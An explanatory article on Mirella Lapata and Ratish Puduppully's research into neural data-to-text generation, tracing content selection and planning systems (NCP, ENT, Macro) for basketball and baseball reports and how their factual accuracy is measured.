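# Mirella Lapata's work on data-to-text generation with content selection and planning

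## Up to 2018: neural game reports that read well but got facts wrong

Data-to-text generation is the automatic production of text from non-linguistic input, such as a table of statistics. It was used early on for weather forecasting, and in the 1990s a system called FOG turned weather statistics into forecasts in English and French. Other uses include hospital summaries and sports reports. Mirella Lapata, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, has published on the problem since 2005. Between 2018 and 2022, Lapata and colleagues built four neural systems that write sports reports from tables. Ratish Puduppully, Lapata's doctoral student, was first author of all four papers. Much of that work is about faithfulness, which means that the input table supports every statement in the text. The neural systems of 2017 wrote fluent reports, but these regularly included statements the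 tables didn't support.

### One game as a table and as a report

Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, illustrate the task with a basketball game that the visiting Boston Celtics won 105–99 against the Indiana Pacers. Part of the input looks like this:

| Player | Team | Points | Rebounds | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaiah Thomas | Boston | 23 | 0 | 5 |
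| Jeff Teague | Indiana | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| Miles Turner | Indiana | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Kelly Olynyk | Boston | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Amir Johnson | Boston | 14 | 9 | 3 |

Each entry is a record. It has a type (points), an entity (Isaiah Thomas), a value (23) and a further feature for whether the player is on the home or the visiting team. The journalist's report opens with the score and the arena, moves on to how well each team shot, and only then gets to individual players: 23 points and five assists for Thomas, then 16 points, six rebounds and four assists for Olynyk. The printed passage skips Teague, who outscored Olynyk. So the writer has made two decisions before wording anything, namely which records to mention (content selection) and in what order. An ordered list of the chosen records is a content plan. (The journalist also brings in injuries and lead changes, for which the table has no column.)

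### Planning before neural networks

Older systems made these decisions in a pipeline with three stages, which Konstas and Lapata (2013) describe in *Inducing Document Plans for Concept-to-text Generation*. Content planning selects and orders the parts of the input to mention, sentence planning chooses the structure and vocabulary of each sentence, and surface realisation turns the result into grammatical text. For the Celtics game, the content plan might list Thomas's points and then his assists. Sentence planning would put both into one sentence with the verb "score", and surface realisation would output "Thomas scored 23 points and had five assists."

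Engineers usually wrote the rules for each stage by hand, after studying example texts and talking to experts, and they had to start again for every new subject. *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems* (Gkatzia, 2016) surveys rule-based systems for gas turbines, scuba dives and neonatal intensive care, and lists this dependence on the domain among the field's main difficulties.

Lapata's early contribution was to learn content selection from examples. Barzilay and Lapata (2005), in *Collective Content Selection for Concept-To-Text Generation*, collected 468 reports of American football games together with the league's database of statistics. By automatic matching of names and numbers, they found that only 7.1% of the database entries had made it into the reports. An ordinary classifier would judge each entry by its own attributes, but entries hang together: if both quarterbacks (the players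 who lead each team's attack) score, a report that gives passing statistics for one will normally give them for the other. Barzilay and Lapata therefore selected all the entries for a game jointly, by minimising a total cost with these parts:

- a penalty for including an entry that the classifier scores as one to omit;
- a penalty for omitting an entry that it scores as one to include;
- a penalty for each linked pair of entries of which only one gets in.

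The links came from the data too. Two entries could be linked if they shared an attribute, such as the same player, and the method kept only the types of link for which a statistical test showed that selecting one entry was associated with selecting the other. There are far too many possible subsets to check one by one, but a computer can quickly find the exact optimum for this particular objective by treating the entries as a network and finding the way to cut it in two that removes the least total connection weight. Joint selection raised the average F-score (which combines precision and recall) from 49.75 to 60.15. Precision was still only about 53%, so many of the entries it selected were ones the journalists had left out. The method did not address ordering or wording.

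Konstas and Lapata added the ordering. Their system generates text from a probabilistic grammar, a set of weighted rewrite rules. The top rule rewrites a document as a sequence of sentences, each with its own sequence of record types. Lower rules rewrite records into fields and fields into words. The system generates a text by finding the best derivation (the chain of rewrites from "document" to the words), as in their *A global model for concept-to-text generation*. They extracted the document-level rules from training texts after automatically aligning words with records. They also tried a more linguistic version, with rules from Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes a text as a tree of relations such as "elaboration".

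On weather forecasts and Windows help guides, both versions beat the same grammar without document planning. Raters scored the coherence of the forecasts at 4.18 (record sequences) and 4.10 (rhetorical trees) out of 5, against 3.59 for the unplanned version. The difference between the two planners was not significant, so using linguistic theory brought no measurable improvement over plain sequences of records. But the documents were small, and an average forecast had 36 records available and was 29 words long. Puduppully and colleagues later wrote that planning with grammar rules worked reasonably well there but did not scale easily to larger databases and longer texts.

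### Encoder-decoder, attention and copying

Neural systems then dropped the separate stages. In an encoder-decoder, the encoder turns each record into a vector (a list of some hundreds of numbers) computed from the record's type, entity and value, and from whether it concerns the home or visiting team. The decoder produces the text one word at a time, using the previous word and a running internal state to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts both parts to make the human-written reports as probable as possible. Nothing in this procedure specifies which records to mention or in what order, so the network has to learn this indirectly, by predicting the next word.

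Attention connects the decoder to the table. At each step, the network compares the decoder's state with every record vector and computes a weight for each record, with the weights summing to 1. It then uses the weighted average of the record vectors to help predict the next word. After the words "Isaiah Thomas finished with", a well-trained network should put most of the weight on the record for Thomas's points.

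Names and numbers remain a weak spot. Puduppully (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation with Neural Planning*, gives the reason: any one name or number is rare in the training texts, and different numbers turn up in similar contexts, so the network learns poor or nearly identical representations for them. A copy mechanism gets around this by letting the decoder take a value directly from a record. In the variant known as conditional copy, the network first computes a probability *p* that the next word is a copy. The probability of a word *w* is then:

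P(*w*) = *p* × (total attention on records whose value is *w*) + (1 − *p*) × (probability of *w* from the vocabulary)

Suppose *p* is 0.9 and Thomas's points record has an attention weight of 0.8. Then "23" has a probability of at least 0.72, however rarely it occurred in training. (The other variant, joint copy, normalises the scores for copying and for vocabulary words together, so they compete directly.) A copied number always comes from the table, but it can belong to the wrong player. If the attention lands on Olynyk's record instead, the decoder will just as readily copy "16" into a sentence about Thomas.

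### RotoWire

By 2017 encoder-decoders had done well on short texts. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) at Harvard thought this was little evidence that they could write whole documents, and built a harder test. Their RotoWire dataset pairs tables of National Basketball Association game statistics with reports by professional writers for fantasy basketball fans. It has 3,398 reports for training, 727 for validation and 728 for testing, and some games have more than one report. On average a table holds 628 records and a report runs to 337 words, much more than in the weather forecasts. The researchers also collected a larger set of reports written by fans, but every system did so badly on it that they concentrated on RotoWire.

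They trained encoder-decoders with joint copy and with conditional copy, and added a reconstruction objective to some of them. This objective rewards the network during training if a further component can recover records from the decoder's internal states. As a baseline they wrote a template system, which fills fixed sentences with values from the table. It opens with the teams and the score, then describes each of the six highest scorers in a sentence of the same form. Whatever the game, it closes by saying that one team will next host the Dallas Mavericks and the other will travel to play the Bulls.

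### Scoring a report against its table

BLEU is the usual automatic measure for generated text. It counts how many sequences of one to four words in the output also occur in a human-written reference, combines the four proportions, and multiplies the result by a factor below 1 if the output is too short. The maximum is 100. A wrong number of points lowers BLEU only slightly, since "23 points" and "24 points" differ by a single word, and Wiseman and colleagues found that for documents BLEU mostly reflected fluency.

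Their alternative rests on the idea that extracting facts from a text is easier than writing a correct text. An extractor pairs every name with every number in the same sentence, and a trained classifier assigns each pair one of the table's 39 record types, or "none". A sentence about Thomas's scoring becomes the record (Isaiah Thomas, 23, points). A program labeled the training data by checking, for each pair in a human report, whether the table held a record with that name and value. The extractor was over 90% accurate on new text and recovered about 60% of the relations it should have found.

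Once a report has been converted into a list of records, it can be scored with simple set operations, which Wang (2020) writes out in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*. Let *T* be the records in the table, *G* those extracted from the generated text, and *R* those extracted from the reference.

- Relation precision is |*G* ∩ *T*| / |*G*|, the share of extracted facts that match the table.
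- Content selection precision is |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|, the share of generated records that the human writer also chose.
- Content selection recall is |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|, the share of the human writer's records that the system also chose.
- Content ordering is 1 minus the normalised edit distance between the two lists, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a record or swaps two neighbours.

For example, a reference might mention Thomas's 23 points, Thomas's 5 assists and Olynyk's 16 points, in that order. A system outputs Thomas's 23 points, Olynyk's 16 points and 7 rebounds for Olynyk, who had 6. Two of the three generated records match the table, so relation precision is 2/3. The same two appear in the reference, so selection precision is also 2/3, and they cover two of the reference's three records, so recall is 2/3. Turning the reference's list into the system's takes two edits (deleting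 the assists and adding the rebounds). Dividing by the length of three gives a distance of 2/3, and the ordering score is 1 minus that, or 1/3. If the system had given Olynyk the correct 6 rebounds, relation precision would rise to 1, but selection precision would stay at 2/3 because the reference doesn't mention rebounds.

The 7 rebounds are a contradicted fact: the table shows the statement to be false. If the system adds that the Celtics have won four games in a row, that is an unsupported fact. It might be true, but it can't be checked against a table for one game with season totals of wins and losses. Relation precision should not change, because none of the 39 record types covers a streak. The correct label for the pair "Celtics, four" is therefore "none", and the claim is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. The system could add ten more claims of this sort without lowering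 its relation precision. The template system ends every report with an invented fixture list, and its relation precision is still 99%. Wang points out that such claims may even raise BLEU, since journalists often write sentences like these.

Besides streaks, the extractor cannot check half-time scores (the table has only quarters), a player's total over the last two games, or a "double-double", which means reaching ten in two statistics and has to be inferred from several records, as Thomson and Reiter (2020) point out in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. It also cannot flag a wrong word, as when a text credits the wrong player with "leading" the team. And it misses many errors of the kinds it can report. When Thomson and Reiter compared an extended version of it with errors that human annotators had marked, it caught 34% of the wrong numbers and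 39% of the wrong names. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, report that the newer automatic checkers in a 2021 competition all struggled with errors that involve computation or inference. Relation precision therefore scores only the claims that the extractor can read, which may be much less than the whole text.

### What the 2017 systems got wrong

Even on this lenient measure the neural systems did badly. Wiseman and colleagues report these test scores, all in percent except BLEU:

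| System | Relation precision | Selection precision | Selection recall | Ordering | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.3 | 18.5 | 64.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Joint copy with reconstruction | 61.2 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| Conditional copy | 71.8 | 22.2 | 27.2 | 8.7 | 14.5 |

The template system has the lowest BLEU score of the three, although it is the most accurate and has by far the highest selection recall. More than a quarter of the facts extracted from the conditional copy system's reports were wrong. The fair benchmark is about 92% accuracy, which is what the human reports scored on the validation data. Conditional copy also mentioned barely a quarter of the records that the journalists had chosen. The template system's much higher recall is less impressive than it looks, because it includes about 50 records per report, against 13 for conditional copy, and would therefore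 match more of the journalists' choices anyway.

It seems safe to conclude that no system came close to ordering content as well as a journalist. Wiseman and colleagues took their validation scores to show that the templates ordered content better than the other systems, but that advantage disappears on the test set.

Human raters broadly agreed with the extractor. They counted 1.48 contradicted facts per sentence for conditional copy, 2.31 for plain joint copy and 0.70 for the journalists' own reports. The last figure seems high for professional writing, which suggests that the counts are noisy. The raters were told to count only supported and contradicted facts, so this check also missed unsupported ones.

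One sample output has most of the problems in a single paragraph, though each sentence would pass in a newspaper. In it, the Utah Jazz beat the Houston Rockets 117–91, and both teams have the same win-loss record. The Rockets then "out-rebound the Rockets" by 49 to 49, which helps them win in front of their home crowd and contradicts the earlier loss in Salt Lake City.

Some of the published figures needed correcting. Wiseman and colleagues fixed an error in the dataset, and Puduppully and colleagues then found that the scoring code ignored numbers written as words, such as "five assists". With both errors fixed, the best Harvard system has a relation precision of 74.8% and the template system 99.9%, a gap about as wide as before. These scores are the baselines for the first Edinburgh system.

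Puduppully blames the use of a single decoder to select content, write fluent sentences, keep them coherent with one another and stay faithful to the table all at once, which was "too much of an ask". Older pipelines had a separate stage for content planning, and Puduppully, Dong and Lapata set out to restore it as part of the neural network.

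## 2018 to 2019: choosing and ordering records before writing

Puduppully and colleagues posted their paper on the resulting system in September 2018 and published it the following July in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. The system, neural content planning (NCP), works in two stages. A planner picks records from the table one at a time to form a list, called the content plan. An encoder-decoder then turns the list into a report without going back to the table.

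If *r* is the table, *z* a plan and *y* the finished text, the probability of the text splits into a planning part and a writing part:

p(*y*|*r*) = Σ p(*z*|*r*) × p(*y*|*r*, *z*), summed over all possible plans *z*

The paper gives three reasons to expect better reports from this split. The decoder's task is easier, since it only has to put the listed records into words. People can read the plan and check it separately from the text. The reports should also contain less repetition, because a plan is unlikely to list the same information in several places.

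### Picking records one at a time

The record encoder is much like those of 2017. It looks up a vector for each of a record's four features, joins the four vectors end to end, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and sets any negative numbers to zero. This gives one vector *r*ⱼ for each record *j*.

Such a vector describes a record in isolation, but whether a record is worth mentioning depends on the others, as Barzilay and Lapata had already recognised in 2005. NCP deals with this through what the paper calls a content selection gate. The network compares record *j* with every other record *k* and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

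αⱼₖ ∝ exp(*r*ⱼᵀ *W*₁ *r*ₖ)

The weighted average of the other records, *c*ⱼ = Σ αⱼₖ *r*ₖ, is the record's context. The gate is computed from the record and its context together, and it rescales the record's vector:

*g*ⱼ = sigmoid(*W*₂[*r*ⱼ; *c*ⱼ])

gated *r*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ ⊙ *r*ⱼ

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices, the square brackets join two vectors, the sigmoid function maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. A gate value of 0.1 reduces the corresponding component to a tenth of its original value. Every record still reaches the planner, some with smaller values than before, so the gate doesn't select anything by itself, despite its name.

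A pointer network selects the records. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) introduced it in *Pointer Networks* for problems whose answer consists of items from the input, such as finding which points in a scatter lie on its outer boundary. An ordinary decoder chooses from an output list of fixed size, so it needs retraining whenever the number of points changes. But attention weights form a probability distribution over the input items, however many there are, so Vinyals and colleagues used them to choose one input as the output instead of blending the inputs. A network trained on 5 to 50 points could then run on 500, where its boundaries covered 99.2% of the correct area but were exactly right only 1.3% of the time.

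NCP's planner is a pointer network built on an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal state along. The state starts out as the average of the gated record vectors. At step *k*, with state *h*ₖ, the probability of picking record *j* is:

p(*z*ₖ = record *j*) ∝ exp(*h*ₖᵀ *W*₃ gated *r*ⱼ)

The vector of the chosen record becomes the next input, so each choice depends on the ones before it. After the records for "Isaiah" and "Thomas", a well-trained planner should give a high probability to Thomas's 23 points. Planning ends when the network points to an end marker. The order of the rows in the table does not affect the plan. Puduppully shuffled the input records at random and got the identical plan.

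### Writing from the plan

Another LSTM reads the plan both forwards and backwards, so the new vector for each record also reflects its neighbours in the plan. The decoder then produces words with attention and copying, as the 2017 systems did, but it attends to and copies from only the plan. The same small numbers recur in many rows of a basketball table, so having around 40 records to attend to instead of 628 gives the decoder far fewer chances to copy from the wrong player. It can still produce a number from its ordinary vocabulary, so a fact left out of the plan may appear in the text anyway.

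Nobody can compute the sum over plans in the formula above. For a table of 628 records there are already about 248 million sequences of length three. Training therefore uses one reference plan per report and maximises

log p(*z*|*r*) + log p(*y*|*r*, *z*)

which is the logarithm of a single term of the sum, and so a lower bound on the logarithm of the whole. The planner and the writer train together and share the record encoder.

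A new game has no reference plan, so NCP searches for the most probable plan, keeping the five best partial plans at each step. It then searches in the same way for the most probable text given that plan alone. If the plan leaves out the game's top scorer, the decoder has no record of that player to copy from, and if it includes a minor substitute, the report will probably include a sentence about that player. The decoder is also trained only on plans taken from human reports, never on the planner's own flawed ones.

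### Recovering plans from human reports

RotoWire contains no plans, so Puduppully and colleagues had to reconstruct them. They ran the fact extractor of Wiseman and colleagues over the journalists' reports and kept the extracted records in order of appearance. The corrected and retrained extractor was 94% accurate on new text and found about 80% of the relations it should have found. For the Celtics–Pacers game, the reference plan begins like this:

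| Position | Records | What the journalist wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Boston, Celtics, 105; Indiana, Pacers, 99 | The result |
| 7–8 | Pacers' shooting: 42% overall, 22% on three-pointers | Boston's defence |
| 9–10 | Celtics' 5 wins and 4 losses | Boston's season so far |
| 11–16 | Isaiah, Thomas, 23 points, 5 assists, 4 shots made, 13 attempted | The leading scorer |
| 17–21 | Kelly, Olynyk, 16 points, 6 rebounds, 4 assists | The second scorer |

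Names take up their own places in the plan because the decoder has to copy them too.

This list leaves out much of the report. The journalist wrote that Boston had more rebounds and assists than its opponent but gave no numbers, so the extractor had nothing to extract. The list also omits Thomas's free throws, 14 of 15, although the report states both numbers. The extractor probably missed them because it only pairs numbers with names in the same sentence, and this sentence calls Thomas "he".

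Because of gaps like this one, the decoder receives a plan without the free throws during training, but is still rewarded for writing "14–of–15". To some extent, this trains it to state numbers that its input doesn't contain, an error that planning should prevent. Puduppully attributes a whole block of invented text in a baseball report to incomplete reference plans.

The same extractor also produces the evaluation scores. NCP's planner therefore learns to imitate the same kind of record lists that the selection and ordering scores use as a reference, an advantage the 2017 systems did not have. This matters less for relation precision, which compares the text with the table.

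### Half the error rate

On the RotoWire test set, Puduppully and colleagues compared NCP with the template system and with the best Harvard system, rescored with the corrected extractor. All figures are percentages except BLEU and the number of correct facts:

| System | Correct facts per report | Relation precision | Selection precision | Selection recall | Ordering | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
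| Template | 54.23 | 99.94 | 26.99 | 58.16 | 14.92 | 8.46 |
| Best 2017 system | 23.72 | 74.80 | 29.49 | 36.18 | 15.42 | 14.19 |
| NCP | 34.28 | 87.47 | 34.18 | 51.22 | 18.58 | 16.50 |

NCP lowers the share of wrong facts from about 25% to about 13%. Its reports also contain more facts, so the number of wrong facts per report falls less sharply, from roughly eight to five. That is a large improvement for one design change, although the template system still makes almost no errors that the extractor can detect.

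NCP's higher selection recall comes partly from stating more facts. In *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2019) extracted an average of 17 correct records from human reports and argued that a system should come close to that number to avoid overloading its text. NCP states twice as many, and only about a third of its facts are ones the journalist also chose.

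As predicted, NCP's reports were less repetitive. On the validation games, 84.5% of the records extracted from them were not duplicates, compared with 72.9% for the 2017 system.

NCP adds both a gate and a planner, so Puduppully and colleagues tested them separately on the validation games:

| Version | Relation precision | Selection recall | Ordering | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.08 | 32.71 | 15.03 | 13.31 |
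| Gate only | 80.55 | 35.23 | 15.12 | 13.52 |
| Planning only | 84.85 | 44.72 | 15.84 | 14.45 |
| Both | 87.51 | 51.21 | 18.57 | 16.19 |

The gate alone accounts for 5.5 of the 12.4 points gained in relation precision, without any plan, by giving the decoder better record vectors. Planning adds between 7 and 10 points, depending on whether the model already has the gate. The gate alone does very little for content selection or ordering. It raises ordering by only 0.1 points without a planner but by 2.7 with one, presumably because information about how records relate to each other is more useful for planning. The choice of copy mechanism hardly matters. NCP with joint copy reaches a relation precision of 87.40, which Puduppully takes as evidence that the planner is responsible for the gains.

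### What a perfect plan would fix

For the validation games, Puduppully and colleagues also gave the text generator the reference plans instead of the planner's. This shows how NCP would perform if its planner always selected and ordered records as the journalist did.

| Plan given to the writer | Relation precision | Selection precision | Selection recall | Ordering | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
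| Predicted | 87.51 | 33.52 | 51.21 | 18.57 | 16.19 |
| Reference | 89.21 | 88.52 | 85.84 | 78.51 | 24.11 |

With plans taken from the reference reports, selection and ordering scores improve greatly, as expected, because the scores are based on those same reports. BLEU rises by half, but relation precision barely improves, with even perfect plans removing only about one in seven of the wrong facts.

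Some of the remaining errors may be extraction mistakes. If the highest achievable score is about 92%, which human reports scored with the 2017 extractor, NCP falls about 4.3 points short with predicted plans and about 2.6 with reference plans. More than half of the shortfall remains with reference plans, so the conclusion also holds under this more generous assumption.

Each entry in a plan points to a record in the table, so a plan can be dull or badly ordered, but it can't contain a false number. The decoder introduces false statements when it writes the text. Puduppully and colleagues also compared NCP's texts with its own plans, using the selection and ordering scores, and found that the texts followed the plans closely, with selection precision above 85%, recall above 93% and ordering above 84%. That precision means that fewer than 15% of the stated facts were absent from the plan.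 About 12.5% of the stated facts were false, and a false fact can't be in the plan, so most of the decoder's departures from the plan appear to have been errors.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that better planning would give better output. Their results support this for the choice and order of content, but the evidence is weak for faithfulness. Planning seems to improve faithfulness mainly by giving the decoder fewer records to copy from, and a plan that made better choices would not reduce that number much further.

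### The human study

Crowdworkers then checked reports on 30 test games. They saw single sentences next to the game's tables and counted the numbers that the tables supported and those that the tables contradicted, with three raters for each sentence. As in the 2017 study, they left out unsupported facts. These are the averages per sentence:

| Text | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 2.98 | 0.28 |
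| Template | 6.98 | 0.21 |
| Best 2017 system | 3.19 | 1.09 |
| NCP | 4.90 | 0.90 |

Puduppully and colleagues report no significant difference between 0.90 and 1.09. In the corresponding table of Puduppully's thesis, an asterisk marks every figure that differs significantly from NCP's, and 1.09 has none. The journalists and the template system contradicted the input data significantly less often than NCP did.

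This result conflicts less with the automatic scores than it seems to, because NCP's sentences contain more facts. Of all the facts that raters counted, the share that were contradicted falls from about 25% to 16%, close to what the extractor found. But NCP's reports still contain nearly one false number per sentence, three times the rate in journalists' reports. The study gives good evidence that planning added correct facts but only weak evidence that it removed false ones.

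Raters also compared whole reports in pairs and chose the better one. NCP's reports scored significantly higher than the 2017 system's for grammaticality and coherence, but well below the journalists'. The evidence on conciseness is unclear because Puduppully calls NCP's lead significant in the text but does not mark it as significant in the table.

### The Warriors in Boston

One of the sample reports printed in the paper covers a game that the Golden State Warriors won 104–88 in Boston. It reads smoothly, and the statistics for individual players are accurate, from Klay Thompson's 28 points to Avery Bradley's 17 points and 10 rebounds. But one sentence gives the Warriors two win-loss records, first the correct 10–2 and then, in "but the Warriors (6-6)", the Celtics' record. The report later lists 18 points for Isaiah Thomas and 17 for Bradley, followed by the claim that the rest of the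 Celtics "combined to score just seven points". Boston scored 88, so the others scored 53, including 11 by Terry Rozier.

Puduppully prints the 39-record plan behind this report, and it contains neither mistake. The plan assigns the 6 wins and 6 losses to the Celtics and includes nothing about the rest of the team. The decoder attached the correct win-loss record to the wrong name and made up the total for the rest of the team. Relation precision may well miss the invented total, since no record type covers it.

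The win-loss error recurs in another sample from the thesis, which gives the Washington Wizards' record as 8–13 and then, later in the same sentence, as 8–15, the record of their opponents, the Denver Nuggets. Again the plan is correct. The layout of the plans may explain the error. A player's first name and surname come directly before that player's numbers, so the decoder can copy them in order. The team names appear only once, at the top with the score, and the wins and losses follow further down as four numbers without team names. The decoder must use the record vectors to match each pair to its team, and in both samples it repeats the team it has just named. The 2017 system made the same kind of mistake when it gave the Jazz and the Rockets identical records.

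The Wizards report also includes Bradley Beal's 26 points, which are in the table but not in the plan. So the decoder sometimes adds correct facts that are missing from its plan.

### Objections to planning everything in advance

NCP completes its plan before it starts writing. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) criticises this separation because the text already written has no influence on what to say next, and proposes a system that selects content while it writes. The objection seems fair about selection. A journalist who has just described a team's poor shooting may then mention the one player who shot well, but NCP can do that only if the planner happened to put the two next to each other. Selecting content during writing would not by itself prevent errors like the 6–6 record, since the right record was already in the plan.

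Puduppully is more concerned about the reference plans. They depend on an extractor that finds nearly every fact in the human reports, which is hard to build for some subjects. Basketball is easier because most of its facts are a name and a number in the same sentence. In baseball, a reporter may write that a pitcher gave up a home run, with no number to match against the table. The extractor Puduppully trained for baseball found only two thirds of the relations it should have, so a planner trained on its output learns from plans that lack the other third.

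## 2019 to 2022: tracking players, planning by paragraph and planning while writing

The second Edinburgh system, ENT, has no planner, so it needs no reference plans. In *Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling*, Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2019) observe that a game report is coherent because it keeps returning to a few players and teams. ENT is an ordinary encoder-decoder with a memory vector for each player and team, which it updates as it generates text, and an attention mechanism organised by player and team.

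### A memory for each player

The memory *u*ₖ of player *k* starts out as the average of that player's record vectors, multiplied by a learned matrix. At each word, the network computes a candidate vector *c* from the decoder's current state and mixes it into the memory:

new *u*ₖ = (1 − *δ*ₖ) ⊙ old *u*ₖ + *δ*ₖ ⊙ *c*

Each component of *δ*ₖ lies between 0, which leaves the memory unchanged, and 1, which replaces it with the candidate. *δ*ₖ is the product of two gates. The first depends only on the decoder's state and can switch off updates for all players at once. The second also depends on the player's existing memory, so some players' memories can change while others do not. The candidate is the same for all players, so their memories differ only in their initial values and in how far each update moved them toward the candidate.

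Attention then works on two levels. Within each player's records, the network computes weights that sum to 1. It computes a second set of weights over the players and teams by comparing the decoder's state with the memories. A record's effective weight is the product of the two. If Isaiah Thomas gets 0.9 among all players and teams, and the points record gets 0.9 among Thomas's records, that record's effective weight is 0.81, and all of Kelly Olynyk's records together can't have more than 0.1. The 2017 systems weighted Olynyk's points directly against Thomas's. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata expected the new arrangement to make the text more precise, and on basketball it did.

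### Baseball reports

They also built MLB, a dataset that pairs about 26,300 Major League Baseball games with reports from the ESPN website. It is five times the size of RotoWire, and its reports average 542 words, compared with 337 in RotoWire. Besides totals for players and teams, the input includes a play-by-play table, which lists the important events in order with the batter, pitcher, inning and score. A game normally has nine innings. Each inning has two halves: the visitors bat first, in the "top", and the hosts bat second, in the "bottom", each time against the other side's pitcher.

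On the test games, the systems compare as follows (in percent):

| System | RotoWire relation precision | RotoWire selection recall | MLB relation precision | MLB selection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 74.80 | 36.18 | 92.19 | 50.12 |
| NCP | 87.47 | 51.22 | 88.11 | 55.13 |
| ENT | 92.69 | 48.51 | 88.29 | 61.14 |

In basketball, ENT makes far fewer errors than NCP, although it does not use a plan. In baseball, the plain encoder-decoder is the most accurate neural system. Puduppully and colleagues inspected its output and found that it tended to write about one or two players and get most of their facts right, whereas ENT covered more but sometimes attached a statement to the wrong player. This is consistent with the recall figures, and it means that a system can score higher on relation precision by saying little.

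The researchers then added ENT's parts one at a time and scored each version on the development games:

| Version | RotoWire relation precision | RotoWire BLEU | MLB relation precision | MLB selection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 79.40 | 14.00 | 92.65 | 51.36 |
| + attention by entity | 93.02 | 14.19 | 93.71 | 52.12 |
| + changing memory | 90.85 | 15.40 | 89.19 | 58.94 |
| + update gate (full ENT) | 91.97 | 15.97 | 88.16 | 61.50 |

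The whole gain in precision comes from the two-level attention. Letting the memory change lowers precision on both datasets, by more than four points in baseball, but raises BLEU on both and recall in baseball. The update gate recovers about half of the lost precision in basketball and none of it in baseball. The version with fixed memories is therefore the best for faithfulness alone. Its precision of 93.02 also beats the 89.21 that NCP scored on the same games with plans taken from the journalists' reports. Organising the table by player seems to have improved accuracy more than supplying a perfect list of records.

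Human raters were less impressed with ENT's accuracy. They counted 0.80 contradicted facts per sentence in its basketball reports and 0.90 in NCP's, not a significant difference. In baseball they counted 0.52 for ENT, significantly fewer than NCP's 0.88 but not significantly different from the plain encoder-decoder's 0.40. But they found ENT's reports significantly more coherent than NCP's in both sports. In one printed sample, the Atlanta Hawks are still "led by the duo of Paul Millsap and Andre Drummond", although Drummond played for the losing side, Detroit.

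### Macro: a plan for each paragraph

The third system returned to planning, but with much larger units. In *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, Puduppully and Lapata (2021) replace the list of single records with a macro plan, which is a sequence of paragraph plans. Each paragraph plan names the players, teams or events that one paragraph will cover, and includes all their records as a string of tokens, with a marker before each value to show its type. For a batter called Cedric Mullins, the string lists the name, the side, four at-bats, two runs, two hits and so on. For half an inning, it lists the players involved and then each play.

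One of their examples is a game that the Kansas City Royals won 9–2 against the Baltimore Orioles. The first six paragraphs of the journalist's report give this reference plan:

1. Brad Keller (the winning pitcher)
2. Keller, Mullins, the Royals, the Orioles
3. Keller
4. Four of the Royals' hitters
5. The bottom halves of the fourth and fifth innings
6. The top half of the sixth inning

Recovering such a plan is much simpler than it was for NCP because it needs no fact extractor. For names, it is enough to search the text for those in the table, allowing for nicknames such as "A's" for the Athletics. Innings are slightly harder, because a journalist may write "in the fourth" without the word "inning". In these cases, Puduppully and Lapata gave the preceding text to GPT-2, an early large language model, and counted the phrase as an inning if "inning" was among the model's ten most likely next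 words. This was right 98% of the time and found 98% of the cases. They then chose the half of the inning, top or bottom, that had more of the paragraph's players in it. RotoWire reports have no paragraph breaks, so the researchers started with one paragraph per sentence and merged paragraphs as long as the first of a pair mentioned everyone in the second.

Players and events can be grouped in an enormous number of ways, but most paragraphs cover only a few of them. About 79% of the paragraphs in the baseball training data concern a single event or a single player, with or without the teams, and about 92% of those in RotoWire concern one or two players. Puduppully and Lapata therefore give the planner a list of candidates containing each player, team and half-inning separately, combinations of players with teams and, for basketball, pairs of players. During training they also add the plans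 used in the human-written report. A new game has no such report, so the planner can't choose a paragraph on four hitters like the one about the Royals.

The planner works like NCP's, with the same kind of gate and a pointer network, but it selects paragraph plans instead of single records. A separate encoder-decoder with attention and copying then generates the report from the whole macro plan. The planner is trained to predict reference plans, and the generator is trained independently to produce human-written reports from those plans. NCP's plan specifies individual statistics, but with a macro plan the generator chooses them from all the records of every player in the plan.

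### How much the paragraph plans helped

Puduppully and Lapata also changed the scoring. The original code ignored repeated facts, which raised the scores of repetitive systems. In one of the baseball samples from 2019, the encoder-decoder reports the same home run by Orlando Cabrera in several consecutive sentences, but the old measures counted it only once. The new scores count every repetition, and for baseball they come from a retrained extractor. With these changes, ENT's relation precision in baseball falls from 88.29 to 81.1, and the encoder-decoder's selection precision falls from 62.0 to 27.8. Scores from 2021 onwards are therefore not comparable with those in the 2019 papers, even for the same system.

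With the new scoring, the test results are:

| System | RotoWire relation precision | RotoWire selection F-score | MLB relation precision | MLB selection F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 82.6 | 24.9 | 91.3 | 33.0 |
| NCP | 87.6 | 36.2 | 81.3 | 44.3 |
| ENT | 91.7 | 40.5 | 81.1 | 44.8 |
| Macro without planning | 81.3 | 28.1 | 92.7 | 42.2 |
| Macro | 97.6 | 42.9 | 94.4 | 46.8 |

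Macro is the most faithful neural system in both sports by this measure. The version without planning gets the same kind of token strings, but in a fixed order, with the teams first, then the four best players and, for baseball, the innings with scoring plays. Planning adds 16.3 points of relation precision in basketball but only 1.7 in baseball, where it doesn't improve the ordering score (21.8 with planning, 21.9 without).

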